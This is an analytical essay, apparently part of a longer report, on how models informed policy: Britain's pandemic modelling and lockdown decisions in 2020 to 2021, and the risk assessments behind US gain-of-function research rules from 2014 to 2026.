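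TFIAM's preliminary results show that benefits exceed costs in every scenario. The modellers also tried several ways to narrow the cost gap between western Europe and the Balkans, Türkiye and the countries further east, hoping more of them would ratify. None won much support, and the governing body asked for the cheapest solution across the region. In May the EU and its member states warned of "scenario fatigue" and suggested that countries with poor emissions data could take interim targets from GAINS, according to the Council of the EU's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026).

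Delegations were due to start negotiating the percentages in October 2026, and the governing body was due to take up the revision on 7 December. The EU supports extending the negotiations to 2028.

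## Pandemic models in Britain, March 2020 and December 2021

In March 2020, British ministers went in eleven days from asking people with a new cough to stay at home to ordering almost everyone to do so. Epidemic models were part of the advice they received. European governments, by contrast, had worked with the acid rain model for years before they signed the sulphur protocol. In December 2021, much the same group of modellers produced scenarios for Omicron, a new variant of the virus, in which several thousand people a day could die. Boris Johnson, who was prime minister on both occasions, added no restrictions in England beyond the fairly light ones already in force.

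### From one infection to a full hospital

An epidemic model starts from the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Its value before anyone is immune or taking precautions is called R0. In March 2020 modellers at Imperial College London assumed an R0 of 2.4 and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. One case therefore leads to 2.4 new cases in roughly the first week, 5.8 in the second and 13.8 in the third.

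R falls when people meet less often or when many of them have become immune. The epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. If R starts at 2.4, people have to cut the contacts that spread the virus by more than 58 per cent (1 − 1/2.4) to bring it below 1. If they cut them by 40 per cent, R is 1.44 and the epidemic keeps growing, but more slowly.

The modeller then converts infections into deaths with the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. The Imperial team estimated this rate at 0.9 per cent overall, ranging from 0.002 per cent for children under ten to 9.3 per cent for people over 80. If 81 per cent of Great Britain's 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9 per cent of those die, about 470,000 people die. The full model, which calculated deaths by age group, gave 510,000.

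Hospitals would fill up long before that. The team assumed that 4.4 per cent of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 30 per cent of those would need intensive care. A million infections would therefore send 44,000 people to hospital, about 13,000 of them to intensive care for ten days each. Britain had a few thousand intensive care beds.

A short delay matters because infections multiply. Suppose 100,000 people have caught the virus and ministers put off a decision for four days. The total will reach 174,000 if infections double every five days and 252,000 if they double every three. After a week the totals are 264,000 and 504,000. Ministers also cannot see this growth as it happens. Under the Imperial assumptions, patients reach hospital about ten days after infection, and in that time infections multiply by four at the slower rate and by ten at the faster one.

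### SAGE and its modellers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives British ministers a single consensus view on the science of an emergency and leaves policy to them. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), part of the second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired the meetings. Civil servants could attend as observers and ask questions or clarify points, but they were not supposed to join the debate.

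The modelling came through a subgroup called SPI-M-O. Grey and MacAskill, who investigated the advice for Reuters in April 2020, reported that models run by teams at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine mostly drove government policy. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) later published the London School model in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*. The model divided the population by age instead of simulating individuals.

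SAGE also had a subgroup for behavioural science, but Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that links between the two groups were "non-existent initially". This mattered because epidemic modellers need to estimate how many people will follow the rules. The government also did not give SAGE clear objectives. Whitty told the inquiry that independent scientists would have found it "very difficult" to start planning a full lockdown without a senior politician telling them to (BBC, 2023).

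Hallett, a retired judge, nonetheless concluded that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under intense pressure and needed no fundamental change. The government's science office had argued the same in its closing submission, calling the structure "fit for purpose" (GO-Science, 2024). She was more critical of how the advice fed into decisions. Between March and May 2020, scientists briefed Downing Street directly, but Vallance found it less clear how their advice reached the ministerial groups that were supposed to carry out the response. Ministers also kept saying they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that SAGE was making the decisions.

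### Report 9

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which the Imperial team published on 16 March 2020, adapted a simulation from pandemic flu planning. The model used census and other data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces across Great Britain, where they could infect one another. In the model, about a third of infections took place at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. The team started the simulated epidemic in early January and adjusted its size until the model reproduced the number of deaths recorded by 14 March.

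They then tried five measures, alone and in combination:

| Measure | Assumed effect on contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | 75% fewer outside the household | 70% |
| The whole household stays at home for 14 days | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home | 50% |
| People over 70 keep their distance | 50% fewer at work, 75% fewer elsewhere, 25% more at home | 75% |
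| Everyone keeps their distance | 25% fewer at work, 75% fewer in the community, 25% more at home | All households |
| All schools and most universities close | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community | Not applicable |

These percentages were assumptions, which the team described as plausible and mostly pessimistic.

With no response, the model projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and a peak demand for intensive care more than 30 times the supply. The best form of "mitigation", which slows the epidemic without stopping its growth, combined the first three measures in the table for three months or a little longer. It halved the deaths and cut peak demand by two-thirds, but patients would still have needed about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide in an emergency. Ferguson and colleagues therefore preferred "suppression", which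 aims to hold R below 1. They thought this would take at least distancing by the whole population, isolation of cases and household quarantine, and possibly school closures. They also thought governments might have to keep these measures up, perhaps with short breaks, for 18 months or more until a vaccine arrived.

The team found that the relative effectiveness of the policies changed little when they varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 or the fatality rate from 0.25 to 1 per cent. The projected number of deaths changes far more, falling from 510,000 to roughly 140,000 at a fatality rate of 0.25 per cent.

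Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, object that the models behind British policy made people too alike. People who have many contacts or catch the virus easily tend to get infected early. Once they are immune, the virus spreads more slowly among everyone else. Wood and colleagues show that the share of people eventually infected, x, satisfies

x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)R0x]^(−1/(λ − 1)),

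where λ is larger the more people differ. They put the British models at a λ of about 1.2 and cite an estimate of 2.9 for England and Scotland. With R0 at 2.4, the formula gives 80 per cent infected in the first case, almost exactly the Imperial figure, and 44 per cent in the second. Deaths would fall in rough proportion, from 510,000 to about 280,000.

That is a serious error if the purpose was to estimate deaths, but it matters less for the choice ministers faced, which depended on whether hospitals could cope with a mitigated epidemic. Projected demand was eight times capacity, so intensive care would probably still have been overwhelmed even if the projection was much too high.

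The other big omission was cost. Ferguson and colleagues stated that they had not considered the economic or ethical side of either strategy. Wood and colleagues attempt a rough calculation. If British restrictions cost £1 trillion and saved 300,000 people who would each have lived ten more years, each year of life cost about £330,000. The health service normally pays up to £30,000 per year of life gained from a new drug. The calculation overstates the cost of the restrictions because it attributes the whole economic loss to them, and an uncontrolled epidemic would also have kept frightened people out of shops and offices. But ministers had no analysis of costs as detailed as the epidemic models. Hallett found that none of the four governments in the United Kingdom had looked seriously enough at the wider effects of a lockdown before imposing one.

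### What moved ministers

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | SPI-M-O's parent committee warns of more than 500,000 deaths |
| 12 March | The government gives up on containing the virus and asks people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| 13 March | Downing Street advisers realise that the country is not ready |
| 16 March | Imperial publishes Report 9; the government advises household quarantine and general distancing |
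| 18 March | The government announces that schools will close |
| 20 March | The government orders pubs, restaurants and gyms to close |
| 23 March | Johnson orders people to stay at home |

The government had received the half-million figure two weeks before Report 9, so the figure alone cannot explain the change of course. Hallett found that all four governments had known even earlier that, in a "reasonable worst case", up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus. She calls February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*.

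The finding that mitigation would also overwhelm hospitals seems to have changed minds, but it is difficult to establish when. At a meeting on 13 March, David Halpern, who ran a behavioural science unit that advised the government, wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper. Ben Warner, a data specialist in Downing Street, expressed the same thought more crudely, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023). Report 9 appeared three days later, but Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their modelling had informed British policy "in recent weeks", so the advisers may have been reacting to early versions of the same results.

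The influence of hospital data is just as hard to separate from that of the model. The Imperial team based its assumption about intensive care on early reports of patients in Britain, China and Italy, so a minister alarmed by its charts was partly responding to the same facts as one alarmed by news from Italian wards.

Lockdowns in other countries also made the option more credible in Britain. Italy had locked down on 9 March, and Spain and France followed within about a week. Whitty later called a national lockdown the "very big new idea" of the pandemic and a "very radical thing to do". Ferguson and colleagues cited China and South Korea as evidence that suppression was possible, at least for a time. If no country had tried suppression, the modellers could have run the same simulation, but ministers would probably have dismissed the result as impractical. Looking to other countries could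 also delay a decision. According to the BBC, the inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March. It also found that the experts had not advised a change because they did not know how far the virus had spread, and that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

Report 9 also cannot explain why advice became law on 23 March. The measures advised on 16 March were close to the minimum that the team said suppression required. The simulation's results depend on how many contacts people have, regardless of whether they stay at home because of a speech or a law. During that week ministers had to judge whether enough people were complying, using hospital figures that reflected infections from before the advice.

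The modelling nonetheless passes the counterfactual test on when the government abandoned mitigation. Mitigation was the existing plan, and no minister was looking for a reason to impose a lockdown. Had the models shown that mitigation would keep intensive care within its limits, the government would very likely have stayed with it for longer. Hallett concluded that by mid-March ministers had "clear and compelling advice" and no real choice left, though she blamed this on their earlier inaction. Dawn's *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus* (2020), a version of the Reuters investigation, put more of the blame on the scientists for being slow to warn of the danger.

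### Twenty-three thousand deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report on 20 November 2025. Its best-known finding is that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

The estimate behind it, a 48 per cent reduction, came from Ferguson's evidence and from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). For this kind of estimate, modellers fit a model to what happened to find when R fell and by how much. They then move the fall a week earlier, rerun the model and count the deaths. The inquiry subtracted that count from the actual toll to get 23,000.

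Critics attacked the figure immediately. UnHerd (2025) called a reduction of almost half "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of other studies) in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson thought the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact.

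In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation partly agreed with them. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, objected to the phrase "modelling has established" in the inquiry's executive summary because it hid the uncertainty. He had also found a more awkward problem, which was that the inquiry had credited the whole effect to the lockdown. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modelled alternative moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown a week earlier.

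On the first point, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. On the second, he replied that Knock and colleagues had not made the assumption clear, and that it did not change the inquiry's position. He wrote that the chair had concluded from all the evidence that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that the model was useful in illustrating this. By that account, the inquiry would have reached the same conclusion without its most quoted number.

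A 48 per cent reduction in deaths is not unreasonably high for the question the modellers asked. If every measure had come a week earlier, the epidemic would have started to shrink from the size it had reached a week before. Deaths would then be 48 per cent lower if infections had been doubling about every seven and a half days, which is slower than the five-day doubling time Ferguson and colleagues used to start their simulated epidemic. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved the voluntary and compulsory measures together. It estimated 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths, with a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69.

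It is much less certain how much of this the compulsory lockdown would have achieved alone. Wood and colleagues point out that governments impose lockdowns after other measures, while cases are still rising, and that every wave eventually falls, so cases would rise before a lockdown and fall after it whether or not it was necessary. Wood had worked backwards from daily deaths, using the usual time from infection to death, and found that new infections in Britain peaked well before 23 March. An earlier Imperial analysis estimated that infections surged until lockdown, but it assumed that R stayed constant afterwards. Wood and colleagues argue that R would instead have dipped as the virus ran out of people to infect inside closed households, then risen gradually towards its higher level among key workers.

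If they are right, the voluntary measures had already started to bring infections down, so an earlier legal order would have saved far fewer than 23,000 people, though earlier advice might have saved many. The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The inquiry said that with earlier restrictions the compulsory lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all", and Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns suppress transmission. The meta-analysis is also consistent with this reading if it measured what legal orders added to precautions people were already taking. It is weaker evidence on timing because governments acted when their own epidemics looked worst, so the countries that locked down early may have been the ones in most danger.

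### Scenarios and forecasts

In the autumn of 2020, a dispute over a chart showed how easily people misread a model's output. At a press conference, Johnson's advisers had shown four scenarios for daily deaths, one of which reached 4,000. By 9 November, officials had revised the chart and England was in its second lockdown. That day, a peer complained in the House of Lords that nobody should have shown the chart to the public. The health minister Lord Bethell replied that the regulator's concern was with the use of the material in press conferences (Hansard, 2020).

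A forecast describes what will probably happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a scenario covers what can happen and with what consequences, but not how likely it is. The 510,000 deaths in Report 9 were also a scenario, which assumed no controls and no changes in behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called that "unlikely", so a lower actual toll does not refute the figure.

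People can think a scenario more or less likely than it is. In the "reasonable worst case" of February 2020, up to 80 per cent of the population would be infected. Ferguson and colleagues' central estimate for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow was 81 per cent. Officials were therefore using "worst case" to describe roughly what was expected if they did nothing, which may have made the danger seem more remote than it was.

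### Omicron

Omicron reached Britain in late November 2021. It spread very fast, but nobody yet knew how often it killed people who had been vaccinated or infected before. In early December the government introduced Plan B for England, which included working from home, masks in more places and Covid passes for some venues. It also sped up booster vaccinations. SPI-M-O then modelled scenarios for a winter without further restrictions. At the upper end of these scenarios, deaths reached several thousand a day.

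On 20 December the cabinet discussed tighter rules for England but added none. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened theirs after Christmas. One estimate put the number of people infected in the United Kingdom at the wave's peak at 5 million, according to the inquiry's summary as reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Deaths stayed far below the upper scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* counts more than 30,000 people who died with Covid between November 2021 and June 2022, an average of about 125 a day rather than 3,000.

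Much of the difference came from severity. If ten million people catch a virus, about 33,000 die if it kills one in 300, and 10,000 die if it kills one in 1,000. Early reports from South Africa suggested that Omicron caused milder illness, but British modellers were wary of relying on those reports because South Africans are younger on average than Britons and had a different history of infection. People may also have reduced their contacts before Christmas without being ordered to.

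Critics took the gap as proof that the modellers had been wrong again. Medley had given the usual defence that December, when Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator, asked him on Twitter why the scenarios did not include a much milder variant. Medley answered that modellers generally model what officials ask them to, and that officials are mostly interested in situations where they have to decide something.

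The answer is reasonable if the scenarios go to an official who knows what she asked for. It is a poor defence once newspapers and ministers see them, because readers naturally take the lowest and highest lines on a chart as the limits of what could happen. If nobody has modelled the outcomes that need no action, the whole set leans towards alarm, however carefully the modellers label each line. A mild scenario, or even a rough judgement of how likely each assumption was, would have helped. (The modellers might fairly have replied that nobody had a sound basis for such a judgement in mid-December.)

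Johnson's refusal in December 2021 is a weak example of a government ignoring a model. In March 2020 the conclusion that hospitals would overflow held for every plausible value of the main inputs, but in December 2021 it depended heavily on one input that researchers would be able to estimate from hospital data within a few weeks. Vaccines had made waiting less dangerous, and ministers now knew how much harm a lockdown caused. They also had a political reason to wait, since about a hundred Conservative MPs had just voted against Covid passes. Waiting was still a considerable gamble, because infections that double every three days multiply by five in a week, and by the time the hospital figures were clear it might have been too late to act on them.

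Hallett did not praise the decision for its result. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that could overcome immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet the governments had no detailed plan for one. She concluded that if the vaccines had been less effective, or the variant as severe as earlier ones, the number of infections would have made the consequences "disastrous".

### Changes since 2020

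In May 2020 the government replaced its ministerial groups with a simpler structure that included a Covid-19 Taskforce, and Vallance told the inquiry that officials gradually learned to ask better questions. From about December 2020, Angela McLean, another co-chair of SPI-M-O, joined the taskforce analysts' meeting every morning, according to her evidence, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The plan for leaving the third lockdown in 2021 depended on data instead of fixed dates, and when the Delta variant spread, all four governments followed scientific advice to postpone the next step.

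The Imperial team published the files needed to reproduce its results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, lists a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which outsiders rerun the code behind a publication. The certificate shows that the program produces the published tables, but not whether people would really have cut their contacts by 75 per cent.

In 2025 Hallett recommended that SAGE invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start of an emergency, and that governments set clear objectives and plan for several scenarios at once. The UK government accepted in March 2026 that one of the failures had been in turning scientific advice into coherent policy, and pointed to changes it had already made to its crisis structures and to a resilience plan from July 2025. Hallett also heard that modellers, clinicians and behavioural scientists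 were again working "somewhat siloed" from one another when mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, spread in 2022.

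## The risk assessment of gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding a small group of virus experiments so that it could study their risks before deciding how to regulate them. Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it is harmless. The government was worried about experiments that might make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, deadlier or more contagious. Officials had time to wait for the analysis because they were not responding to an outbreak, as British ministers were when they turned to epidemic models in 2020. The analysis ran to about a thousand pages, but the rules officials have written since all define their scope in words rather than numbers.

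### Eighteen projects on hold

The dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories reported making H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. One was Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the main researchers and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and then kept the pause going for about a year.

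In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox, which revived the debate over gain-of-function research. That October, the government paused projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, had more than 250 active projects with one of these viruses in the title, and the pause applied to 18 of them. Officials selected those 18 because they met the definition, without estimating the risk of any of them.

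The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to advise on how to study the risks and then on how to judge future proposals.

### Two estimates from the same accident records

NSABB received one estimate almost at once. Its *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) includes the manuscript that became *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health security centre, supported the pause and wanted a quantitative assessment by people with no stake in the result. They offered a calculation to show that such an assessment was possible.

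Between 2004 and 2010, four workers were infected in American biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest grade of containment, while handling the most tightly controlled pathogens. This happened over 2,044 laboratory-years, so the infection rate was 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In simple models, the chance that a worker infected with transmissible flu would start an uncontrolled outbreak was 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory doing this work a chance of about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 of causing a pandemic each year.

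Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's people. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, which brought the expected toll to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (Their paper gives 2 million as the lowest toll of a pandemic, but this must be a slip. A quarter of 7 billion people, at a 1 per cent death rate, is about 17 million deaths, and only that figure fits the expected toll of 2,000. The smaller number has nonetheless travelled, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeats it.)

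In January 2015, Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* used the same accident records and reached a very different estimate. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate of viral infections below one per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered that rate for each safeguard in his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that an infection there would spread to other people far less often than once every 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible because the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

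The upper ends of the two ranges differ by a factor of about 30 million, the lower ends by about 40 million. The assumptions behind the larger gap are these:

| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the estimate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Only viral infections count, and there was less than one instead of four | 4 |
| Risk depends on the number of people, and his laboratory had 10 instead of the average 34 | 3.4 |
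| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent infections | 10 |
| Vaccination protects workers | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs protect workers after an exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine keeps exposed workers away from others | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 |
| All of them together | About 40 million |

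### How much of the gap survives

Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They called the factor of 10 for equipment and training arbitrary. Fouchier himself had said that nobody knew the exact value. They also accused Fouchier of double counting, because many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

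The first row of the table has a statistical problem, because seeing no infections in 70,000 person-years does not show that the true rate is below one in 70,000. If the true rate were three in 70,000, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so the usual upper limit is three in 70,000. Fouchier also left bacterial infections out of the count but included the years that people had spent working with bacteria.

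A more basic difficulty is common-cause failure, as in reactors. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose together they cut the risk 500-fold when someone notices and have no effect otherwise. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, they cut the overall risk only about tenfold. Fouchier thought his monitoring made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but his multiplication works only if well under one in 500 goes unnoticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff had sent out dangerous material they believed was safe. The sending laboratory's precautions do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

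Fouchier also objected, fairly, that an average over American laboratories is poor evidence about a purpose-built one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had conceded that such laboratories might be safer. Fouchier noted too that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, but this is weak evidence because both sides would expect it. If ten laboratories had done such work for ten years, the expected number of infections at the 0.2 per cent rate would be only 0.2.

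Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger case on most points. Their range of risk estimates is still enormous, and its upper end combines a 60 per cent death rate with easy spread, which may never occur together. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance per year of an escape by a route that Fouchier overlooked, that route accounts for practically all the risk.

They also questioned Fouchier's consistency. He had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the case for the work was that ferret results help to predict human pandemics. If the results carry over poorly to people, both the risk and the benefit of the work are lower.

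### Gryphon's ratios

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to do the official assessment. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts. The firm modelled laboratory accidents quantitatively. It treated theft and deliberate misuse "semi-quantitatively" because nobody has good data on what a malicious person will try. It assessed benefits separately.

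Gryphon measured how much a modification would change the risk relative to work with an ordinary strain of the same kind of virus. In this comparison, the least certain inputs cancel out. Suppose a modification doubles the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic and triples the deaths that follow. The risk is then six times that of the ordinary strain, whether workers are infected once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million. Data on human error in laboratories are limited and many accidents go unreported, so this was a sensible way to avoid the dispute between Fouchier and his critics.

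It also left their question unanswered. A sixfold increase in risk is negligible if the ordinary strain's risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a thousand, so anyone deciding whether an experiment is acceptable needs to know roughly how risky the ordinary strain is. The choice of ordinary strain also matters, because a modified virus that looks alarming compared with seasonal flu may look unremarkable compared with the 1918 pandemic virus. In February 2016 Casagrande discussed using the 1918 virus, which some laboratories already held, as the comparison.

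The study found that making a virus spread more easily between people could raise the pandemic risk considerably, while many other modifications would add little. Readers who wanted absolute figures worked them out anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes Gryphon's work to imply a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in American research of this type would cause a pandemic (one every 1,000 to 50,000 years), with a similar additional risk from deliberate misuse. The range is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's, but its upper end is still fifty times its lower end.

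### Why the benefits stayed in words

Gryphon Scientific's evidence on benefits came largely from interviews. Its *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) has separate sections for people who study wildlife, run disease surveillance and make public health policy, among others. The people interviewed could describe how a finding might help someone choose a vaccine strain, but they could hardly estimate how many lives it would save or how likely it was that another method would have found the same thing.

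Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued that this last comparison was the one that mattered. Money spent on a risky experiment cannot go to safer flu research, so the experiment's benefit is only what it adds beyond the best alternative. They thought this added benefit was small. They were not persuaded by the appeal to unforeseen discoveries, because the alternatives might yield them too.

Gryphon assessed risks and benefits separately, expressing risks as ratios and benefits as descriptions. Because one cannot be subtracted from the other, anyone using the study would have to weigh them by judgement.

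### The advisory board's category

The board had little time to absorb a great deal of analysis. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained that the public had less than a month to comment on the thousand-page report, so he confined himself to the chapter on accidents. A working group had drafted its recommendations by 23 December 2015, two weeks before Gryphon presented its results to the full board, which considered both at the same January meeting (NSABB, 2016). The group had some knowledge of the study by then, because Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, had briefed the board on progress in September. But the study was only one of four inputs listed in NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015), alongside existing policy, ethics and the views of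 interested parties.

The discussion questions in NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016) give some idea of what the board wanted from Gryphon. One was which studies were of greatest concern and which were of less, and a comparative study can answer that. None was about how large a risk would be acceptable.

In May 2016 the board recommended extra review for "gain-of-function research of concern", which meant work that experts could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen likely to be both highly virulent and capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people. The board gave no numerical probability for "likely". The 2014 pause had covered work that made any of three kinds of virus either more harmful or more transmissible. The new category required both traits but was not limited to those viruses.

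Defenders of the study can point to this narrowing. NSABB said Gryphon's results informed its advice, and those results did separate a few worrying kinds of experiment from many others. If Gryphon had found that every modification raised the risk about equally, the board would have had trouble justifying such a small category.

The category already existed, which weakens this defence. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby defined potential pandemic pathogens as new microbes that combine "likely human virulence with likely efficient transmission in humans", and complained that "gain of function" was too broad a term. The board's two conditions are nearly the same. Gryphon's work may have made members more confident about leaving other experiments alone, which would be conceptual use. But little, if anything, in the recommendations seems to have depended on the size of one of its estimates.

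### From the 2017 framework to the 2024 policy

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Its director, Francis Collins, said the research helped develop countermeasures against fast-changing pathogens, according to The Verge Today (2017). A new framework from the health department adopted the board's two conditions and sent qualifying proposals to a panel of government experts. The panel had to judge, among other things, whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks and whether a safer method would suffice.

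NIH had used similar tests before anyone commissioned Gryphon. Its earlier criteria for H5N1 projects, as listed in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, required that there be no feasible, less risky alternative and that biosafety risks "can be sufficiently mitigated and managed". The agency had spent three years on a risk assessment, but the 2017 framework still left the panel to decide how much mitigation was sufficient. In 2018 the panel cleared flu projects at both laboratories that had started the controversy. The department did not publish the panel's reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel had used any figures.

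In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged this framework with older rules on research that people could misuse. One of its two categories of research relied on a list of pathogens and a list of experimental outcomes, and the other on a definition of enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 federal policy on gain-of-function research was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the government to replace that policy. The order arose from the dispute over whether Covid-19 had started in a laboratory and was not based on a new risk estimate. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin with the potential to cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity ...", as quoted by the University of Maine. NIH ended support for such work in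 countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspended the rest. Grant holders had until the end of June to report whether their projects were covered, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that NIH and other funders paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubted that these projects belonged in the same category as pandemic flu research. A definition based only on whether a microbe becomes more harmful cannot distinguish the two, but even a bad risk model could have. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, an accident is dangerous only if the infected worker is likely to start an outbreak that nobody can stop. Such an outbreak is so much less likely for tuberculosis than for a new flu that an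 estimate wrong by a factor of 100 would probably still have distinguished them.

### "Non-trivial likelihood"

The replacement policy was due within 120 days of the order but took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers projects that meet two conditions. A project must aim at, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

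The policy's drafters call this a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise describes a shift from listed pathogens to potential consequences. But the new approach does not require anyone to calculate a risk. Research that merely "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes may go ahead if a new independent body finds that it is not of the banned kind. Potential here means a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy used almost the same wording.

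Suppose experts think an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible. That chance is surely non-trivial, but the choice between a review and a ban depends on whether it is also "substantial", a word the policy doesn't define. One reviewer might draw the line at 5 per cent and another at 50, and both would be following the policy. Applicants must submit a full risk-benefit assessment, but it doesn't have to include any numbers. In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby hoped that quantitative assessments of individual experiments would become the norm.

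Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would complicate matters. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

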